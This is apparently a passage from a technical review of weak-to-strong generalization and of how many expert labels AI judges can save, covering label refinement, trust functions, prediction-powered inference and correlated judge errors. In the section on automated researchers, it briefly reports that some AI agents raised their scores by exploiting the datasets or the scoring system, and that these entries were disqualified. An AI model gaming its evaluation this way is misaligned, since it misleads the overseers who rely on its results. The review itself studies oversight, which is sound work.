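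Burns and colleagues saw the same pattern in their preference data. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the training data once. Stopping at the peak, which requires expert labels to find, would have raised PGR by about 0.05. On the language tasks, it would have raised PGR by 0.15 compared with training to the end, and by 0.10 compared with using weak labels to decide when to stop.

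Their students' rate of agreement with the teacher was also often higher than the teacher's accuracy. If a teacher is 70% accurate and the student agrees with it on 80% of examples, the student must be copying a mistake on at least 10% of all examples. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to human supervisors. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes, but will have had no similar training in predicting the mistakes of a small language model.

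The correct answers to many of these tasks also probably appeared in some form in the students' training text, so knowledge that people haven't written down may be harder to bring out with weak labels. One small test suggests that doing so is at least possible. Burns and colleagues used labels from AlexNet, an old image classifier, to train models built on DINO, a method that learns from images without any labels, and these students clearly outperformed AlexNet.

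Beating the teacher is also a lower standard than consistency, which requires the student to approach the best possible answer as the data grow. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, proved that two common approaches, ordinary training on weak labels and *label refinement*, can fail to be consistent. In label refinement, the strong model reads some of the teacher's labeled examples and then writes new labels itself.

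In this setup, the strong model starts out with several ways of answering a question, such as reasoning carefully or repeating a popular belief, but uses them in the wrong proportions. The teacher's labels reflect the right proportions but contain errors. Ordinary training on these weak labels produces a compromise between the model's biases and the teacher's, which is still biased.

Refinement avoids copying the teacher's answers, but the strong model has to infer from the examples which way of answering the developer wants. If it infers this correctly for 90% of questions, the other 10% of its new labels still come from the wrong way of answering, however many questions it relabels. Somerstep and colleagues describe an idealized procedure that converges to the truth, but they say it may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

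### Nine AI agents search for a better method

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents. The main task was again to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat (0.5 billion parameters), and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base (4 billion).

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days (800 agent-hours) and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents came up with their own ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings and code. Each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion. In a separate run without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

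Several of their methods resemble ideas from the theory:

- One trained the student on the half of the examples about which the teacher was most confident, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. Its PGR was 0.68.
- Another kept the half of the examples whose weak labels best fitted the student's own grouping of similar examples, as Lang and colleagues' theory would suggest. Its PGR was 0.75.
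- A third estimated how often the teacher errs on different kinds of example by comparing its labels with the student's initial opinions. This is close to Dawid and Skene's procedure, and it works like a difference classifier trained without expert labels. Its PGR was 0.78.
- A more elaborate method looked for a pattern in the student's internal activations that separates better responses from worse ones. It also rewarded the student for giving the same verdict when the two responses swapped places. Its PGR was 0.93.

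The methods did not always work on other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one reached a PGR of 0.94 at judging answers to math problems. At judging code it reached 0.47, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on math but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's initial predictions, which were much less accurate for code.

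Wen and colleagues also adapted the third method in the list to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels. Anthropic describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method, but the method's PGR of 0.78 was well below that of the best methods, so a better one might still work at that scale.

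The search depended on expert labels. The students never trained on them, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and a server scored every submission against hidden expert labels. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, this essentially turned the test set into a validation set. The 0.97 therefore came from a long search with expert feedback, and a developer with no expert labels should expect less. The math and code results are a fairer guide to what that developer can expect, although the researchers allowed some tuning there too.

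Some agents also raised their scores by exploiting the datasets or the scoring system instead of finding a better way to learn from the teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these exploits. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, and recommends that people inspect automated researchers' methods as well as their results.

### Learning which weak labels to trust

Other methods use expert labels from one task to decide which weak labels to trust on another. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) trains a classifier to predict whether the student can already answer a question correctly. If the predicted probability is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the teacher's label, which the method first adjusts slightly toward the labels of similar questions.

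The classifier learned from expert labels for ARC, a set of science questions. The paper doesn't state how many labels it used, but training sets of this kind typically have 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The table shows PGR for a student with 14 billion parameters and a teacher with 1.8 billion. SciQ has science questions, and the other two datasets test reading comprehension.

| Training method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
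|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's labels only | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| With the confidence loss | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Adjusted labels, no ARC labels | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| ARC labels, but no selection | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Full method | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The full method did best on all three datasets, but selection explains only part of its advantage. On SciQ and BoolQ, either adjusting the weak labels or training on the ARC labels as a side task produced most of the improvement without selection.

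With the much weaker GPT-2 as teacher, the full method's PGR on BoolQ was only 0.15, and the student trained with the confidence loss did worse than the teacher, with a PGR of −0.11. The classifier also transferred poorly to distant tasks. After training on ARC, its AUC for predicting whether the student knew the answer was 0.89 on SciQ but 0.48 on grade-school math problems, no better than guessing.

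In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use a small neural network, called a trust function, to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether the teacher's label is correct. This is a difference classifier with more information about the weak labeler than Zhang and Chaudhuri's, which used only the example. The method trains the student on the most trusted labels and discards the rest instead of sending them to an expert.

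The table shows the students' accuracy in percent. Each student was trained on the same number of examples in all three conditions. The teachers had between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

| Student and task | Before training | Unfiltered weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, general knowledge | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| OLMo2-13B, general knowledge | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
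| Qwen3-8B, competition math | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, chess puzzles | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| OLMo2-13B, chess puzzles | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report progress relative to the untrained student, which is a stricter standard than PGR. The teacher in the first row was only 52.6% accurate, so even the untrained student would have had a PGR of 0.78.

In chess, trusted weak labels beat expert labels for Qwen3-14B, mainly because the trust function selected better training puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the selected puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, accuracy was 43.6%, almost the same as with the teacher's moves. The selected puzzles were easier than average. A chess engine also rated some of the teacher's supposedly wrong moves above the official solutions.

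These results required many expert labels. The trust function for general knowledge was trained on about 100,000 labeled questions from MMLU, and the one for competition math on about 7,500 easier problems from MATH. The one for chess was trained on 50,000 labeled puzzles, and the teacher had trained on another 10,000. The expert-trained students trained on at most 2,000 labeled examples per general-knowledge dataset and 50,000 chess puzzles, so in chess the method used more expert labels than the training it was meant to replace.

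Using the MMLU labels still makes sense if they already exist and the trust function works on many new datasets. But MMLU also consists of multiple-choice questions, so a student might learn a great deal by training on its labels directly, which the main comparison doesn't test. *Weaker Than You Think* raised the same objection about expert labels used for validation.

Far fewer labels might be enough. In a separate test on chess, a trust function trained on 1,000 puzzles had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.96 for one trained on 50,000. That test didn't measure how well students would learn from the labels it selected.

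The expert labels also have to come from a similar kind of task. Trust functions trained on MMLU worked well on other multiple-choice datasets, with an average AUC of 0.92. One trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions had an AUC of 0.56, barely better than guessing.

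## What can only expert labels settle, and how many are needed?

Most of the successful weak-to-strong methods used some expert labels. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that a learner with several weak labelers can't always do without expert labels. A weak labeler's usefulness to a student depends on which of its errors the student learns, and even unlimited unlabeled data can't reveal how large those errors are.

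In one of Li and Cai's examples, the weak labelers' average squared error is 5 in both of two settings, but the student's squared error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The settings differ only in whether the largest errors lie in a direction the student can represent.

### Two worlds with the same weak labels

Suppose the expert gives each example a numerical score. Every example has three features, u, z and v, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Two weak labelers give the scores

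first labeler: 2u + z + v

second labeler: −2u + z − v.

The student can use u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z from the first labeler and −2u + z from the second. The expert's score is u/2 + v in world 1 and −(u/2 + v) in world 2. The examples, the weak labels and the trained students are identical in both worlds, so the learner cannot use them to determine which world it is in.

The learner must now choose a weight for each labeler. With weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second, the student learns (4w − 2)u + z. The best coefficient for u is 1/2 in world 1, which requires w = 5/8, and −1/2 in world 2, which requires w = 3/8.

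| Weight on the first labeler | Student's squared error in world 1 | Student's squared error in world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5/8 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 3/8 | 3 | 2 |

Without expert labels, the safest choice is an even mix, which is 0.25 worse than the best weights in either world. Li and Cai prove that no method can guarantee a smaller loss without them.

The learner also can't tell whether to use the student at all. A student trained on the first labeler's labels has a higher squared error than the labeler in world 1 (4.25 versus 3.25) but a lower one in world 2 (8.25 versus 11.25).

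### How many expert labels decide the weights

If these two worlds are the only possibilities, one accurate expert label is enough to distinguish them. On an example with u = v = 1, the expert's score is 1.5 in world 1 and −1.5 in world 2.

A learner without this information can multiply each expert score by u and average the results. The average approaches 1/2 in world 1 and −1/2 in world 2, and with 25 expert labels it has the wrong sign less than 1% of the time. If the learner sets the weights from this average, its expected loss after n expert labels exceeds that of the best weights by 1/n, so it needs more than four labels to do better than an even mix.

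The same reasoning works for any number of weak labelers. For the students that Li and Cai consider, training on a mix of labels gives the same result as mixing the students trained on each labeler separately. The learner only has to know how the expert's labels relate to the differences between these students, and m students have at most m − 1 independent differences. With n expert labels, the expected loss is at most

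v²d/n,

where d is the number of directions that the learner still has to resolve and v² is an upper limit on the mean square of the expert's scores. Five weak labelers leave at most four directions, so if v² is 1, 400 expert labels keep the expected loss to 0.01 or less. This number is the same for a student with a thousand features and one with a million. The larger student will usually need more weak labels, but those are cheap. In Li and Cai's simulations, doubling d from 2 to 4 and again to 8 roughly doubled the loss each time, as the theory predicts.

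The learner can reduce d if it has the exact equations for how the weak labelers learned from the expert, such as least squares on known features, because the weak labels then reveal part of the expert's rule. Nobody has such equations for language models, so a developer who uses several AI judges should expect to need expert labels for all m − 1 directions.

### When expert labels alone do better

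Choosing weights for the weak labels takes few expert labels, but even the best weights may leave some error. A learner trained only on expert labels starts out worse but keeps improving as it gets more of them.

Suppose the expert's rule depends equally on 1,000 features, the rule and the noise in the expert's scores each have a variance of 1, and the best weighted mix of five weak labelers has an error of 0.10. With 1,000 expert labels, Li and Cai's formulas give an error of about 0.10 for the weighted mix and at least 0.50 for any method that uses only the expert labels. At around 10,000 expert labels, using only the expert labels gives the lower error. Mallen and Belrose saw a similar reversal with budgets large enough to buy several thousand expert labels.

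Starting from the weighted mix and using the expert labels to correct its remaining errors might beat both options, but the comparison leaves this out.

The theory covers squared error and students whose predictions are linear in their training labels, such as a new final layer on a frozen network, but not ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network. All of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data, and they leave open how often a weak labeler's accuracy is a poor guide to its value in practice.

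Experiments with real language models give some evidence that a teacher's value depends on the student as well as on the teacher's accuracy, although they don't test Li and Cai's formulas. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained students on weak labels for 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes had differed more from the teacher's before training. The correlation between the similarity of their mistakes and the student's gain was −0.85, and it was still −0.35 after they controlled for the difference in accuracy.

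### Measuring a system with a few expert labels

Expert labels are also needed to measure how good a finished system is. *Prediction-powered inference* combines many scores from a cheap judge with a few from an expert, using the same correction as the doubly robust loss.

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of an AI system's answers are acceptable:

1. An AI judge scores 10,000 answers and accepts 80% of them.
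2. An expert scores 200 other answers, chosen at random, and accepts 76%.
3. The judge scores the same 200 answers and accepts 84%, so it is 8 points too generous.
4. The developer subtracts the 8 points from 80% and gets an estimate of 72%.

The expert's labels alone would have given 76%. The judge's scores suggest that the 200 answers happened to be better than average, and the estimate allows for that. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate a valid confidence interval around such an estimate without assuming anything about the judge.

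As in training, a poor judge can add more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge a weight λ, as Shoham and colleagues do for weak labels:

estimate = expert's average + λ × (judge's average on the large sample − judge's average on the expert's sample).

With λ = 1, this is 76 + (80 − 84) = 72, as before.

The best λ also shows how many expert labels a judge can save. Let σ_s and σ_j be the standard deviations of the expert's and the judge's scores, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If the judge has scored so many answers that its average on the large sample is practically exact, the variance with n expert labels is

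(σ_s² − 2λρσ_sσ_j + λ²σ_j²)/n.

This variance is lowest at λ = ρσ_s/σ_j, where it equals σ_s²(1 − ρ²)/n. With the expert's labels alone, the variance is σ_s²/n, so adding the judge makes each expert label worth up to 1/(1 − ρ²) expert labels used alone.

At ρ = 0.5 the factor is 1.33, so 750 expert labels are as useful as 1,000 would be without the judge. At ρ = 0.9 it is 5.3, and about 190 are enough. More scores from the same judge can't reduce these numbers. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that for yes-or-no scores and randomly chosen expert labels, no other unbiased estimate does better unless it also models how the scores depend on the content of each answer.

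### A judge no better than the system it evaluates

Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, ρ² is at most 1/2, so the judge can at best halve the number of expert labels needed. The judge is likely to be no more accurate when the system is a new model that outperforms existing ones.

Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the judge also makes at least 100 mistakes. If the judge catches 80 of the wrong answers, it misses 20, so at least 80 of its mistakes must be false alarms. If it catches all 100, it must raise at least 100 false alarms. In either case, no more than half of the answers it flags are wrong.

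That is enough to limit the correlation. Let a be the share of answers that are wrong, b the share that the judge flags, c the share of flagged answers that are really wrong, and r the share of wrong answers that the judge catches. Then

ρ² = [(c − a)/(1 − a)] × [(r − b)/(1 − b)].

The first factor is at most 1/2 when c is at most 1/2, and the second is at most 1 when the judge's flags are better than chance. The judge that catches all 100 wrong answers and raises 100 false alarms has a ρ² of 0.44, which makes each expert label worth 1.8 labels.

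This limit applies even to highly accurate judges. A judge that is right 99% of the time can at most halve the number of expert labels needed to evaluate a system that is also right 99% of the time. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, it can reduce the number needed by at most a factor of four.

A judge can be even less useful when the systems it scores are right on every question it gets right, and on some others too. If the questions are yes-or-no, such a judge saves at most about 11% of the expert labels. Its uncorrected scores would also rank the systems in exactly the wrong order, because a better system disagrees with the judge more often.

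In Dorner and colleagues' tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers, the possible factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama2-7B on MMLU. The factor was often far below two on MMLU.

The limit also applies to the earlier company with 10,000 code changes, because the AI judge makes more mistakes (400) than the agent (200). The judge's ρ² is only 0.21, so 400 random expert reviews combined with its verdicts are about as informative as 500 without them.

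But the company can do better by choosing which changes to review. With the same judge, it got a standard error of 44 from reviewing 100 flagged and 300 unflagged changes. Random sampling would need more than 900 reviews, over twice as many, to be as precise. This gain is possible because the proof assumes that the expert's sample is random. Dorner and colleagues mention selective sampling as a possible way around the limit, along with tasks where judging an answer is much easier than producing one.

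### Getting more from the same judge

Several methods from 2026 try to use the judge's scores more efficiently. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the system's failure rate together with how often the judge flags real failures and how often it flags acceptable answers. They use the expert labels to set a plausible range for each of the judge's two rates. If the expert finds 20 failures and the judge flagged 16 of them, they assume that the judge catches between about 67% and 87% of failures.

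The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods that also treat all answers alike. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. If the error is mostly random, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 43% more expert labels. But the estimate can be biased when the true rates lie outside the assumed ranges.

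Another option is to keep the judge's probabilities, which adds almost no cost. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked three language models for the probability of each category instead of only the most likely one. They then used the answers, corrected with human labels, to estimate how categories of text vary across sources, places and years. With small labeling budgets, keeping the probabilities saved a modest share of the human labels: 6–12% for opinion in news sentences, 7–11% for types of protest and 0–6% for hate speech.

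*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which items people should label when the aim is to measure how well an AI judge agrees with human labels. The method draws 20 random candidate samples and picks the one where the judge's agreement with other AI models is closest to their agreement on the full dataset. People then label that sample. On average, this needed 32.5% fewer human labels than random selection. However, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, and the method works only if samples that are typical for the other models are also typical for people.

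These savings are worth having, but none comes close to replacing the expert. Methods that use no expert labels solve a different problem. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) measure how much a judge's scores change when irrelevant details such as formatting change, then shrink the scores and add noise to limit the effect. Their standard is the score the judge would have given without the bias, and they point out that this score may be wrong. A judge that consistently misses a security hole could pass such a test.

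### Why more judges may add little

A developer might hope to replace the expert with a large panel of AI judges, but this works well only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose that each of n judges has errors with variance σ², and that every pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ. The average of their errors then has variance

σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

An average of k independent judges would have variance σ²/k, so the panel is worth

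k = n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. With nine judges and ρ = 0.44, k is 9/4.52, or about 2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.44, or 2.3.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges labeled 1,000 items from each of four datasets. They decided whether one sentence follows from another in MNLI and SNLI, which of two explanations fits a story in AlphaNLI, and which of two responses is better in RewardBench. For each judge, Kohli marked every item 1 if the judge was wrong and 0 if it was right, then calculated the Pearson correlation for each of the 36 pairs of judges and put the average into the formula above.

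| Dataset | Average correlation | Independent judges the nine are worth | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy of best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The panel was less accurate than its best judge on three of the four datasets. Identifying the best judge takes correct labels, so a developer without an expert couldn't just use that judge. Dawid and Skene's method, which relies on the judges' errors being independent, didn't solve the problem. It was 1.3 points less accurate than a majority vote on MNLI and 0.8 points more accurate on AlphaNLI.

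Hard items can make judges' errors correlate even if the judges have nothing else in common. To check for this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among MNLI items with similar levels of human disagreement. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explains only a small part of the correlation.

The correct label for the first three datasets is the majority vote of 100 people, so some shared "errors" might be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, which is only slightly better. RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers, had the lowest equivalent number of independent judges.

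Choosing judges from different developers helped less than one might expect. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation on MNLI from 0.39 to 0.46.

Goel and colleagues used a different measure of similarity, called CAPA, which compares how often two models give the same answer with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would. It is 0 if the two rates are equal and 1 if the models always agree. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions. If they were independent, they would agree 82% of the time. If they actually agree 91% of the time, CAPA is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

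In this simple case, CAPA equals the correlation between the models' errors. But Goel and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and the probabilities models gave to every option, so two models that choose different wrong answers count as less similar. Kohli's measure treats both answers as wrong, regardless of which options the models chose. CAPA values therefore shouldn't be used in the formula for the number of independent judges.

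Goel and colleagues' main result is that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. The trend appeared on both question sets they tested. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but if the trend has continued, panels of today's models may be worth even fewer independent judges.

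The judges in Goel and colleagues' study also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The judges had to decide from their own knowledge whether free-text answers were right. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers to be correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. Across nine judges, similarity still predicted a higher score after the study controlled for the evaluated model's accuracy. One likely reason is that a judge tends to accept a mistake it would have made itself.

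In Li and Cai's terms, disagreements between weak labelers reveal how their errors differ but not the error they all share.

### Errors too rare for a random sample

An expert could expose such a shared error, but only by looking at an example of it. Suppose one action in 1,000 contains a serious error that every AI judge misses, and an expert reviews 500 actions chosen at random. The chance that none of them contains the error is

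(1 − 0.001)^500 = 0.606,

or about 61%. An agent that takes a million actions would make this error about 1,000 times, and the expert would probably not have seen it once.

It takes about 3,000 reviews to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and about 10,000 on average to see ten. If there are 20 kinds of error, each as rare as this one, 500 reviews will miss about 12 of them.

Prediction-powered inference doesn't remove this problem. Its estimate is right on average over many possible samples, but a developer has only one. In 61% of samples, the expert sees no case of the error, so the correction misses it. If the expert finds one case among the 500, the method estimates that the error affects 0.2% of actions, twice the true rate.

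Li and Cai include a term for rare cases in their theory. If a kind of example makes up a share p of the data and the expert's scores on it can be as large as B, then missing it adds up to

pB²(1 − p)^n

to the expected loss after n random expert labels. With p = 0.001, B = 100 and n = 500, this comes to about 6. With B = 1, it would be 0.0006. Rare cases can therefore dominate the loss when each one is serious enough, and more unlabeled data doesn't help.

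An alternative is to review the actions most likely to contain serious errors. Suppose a filter selects the 5% of actions that involve passwords, payments or deleted files, and these contain 80% of the serious errors. The serious error rate among them is 1.6%, so reviewing 500 of them would find about eight serious errors, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 3,000.

The other 20% of the errors are even harder to find, because they are spread over the remaining 95% of actions at a rate of about 1 in 4,750. Another 500 reviews there would have about a 90% chance of finding none of them. A developer can build a filter for errors that people already know to look for, and can plant examples of those errors to check that the judges catch them. Random review may be the only way to find a kind of error that nobody has thought of, and the developer can't know in advance how many reviews that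 will take.
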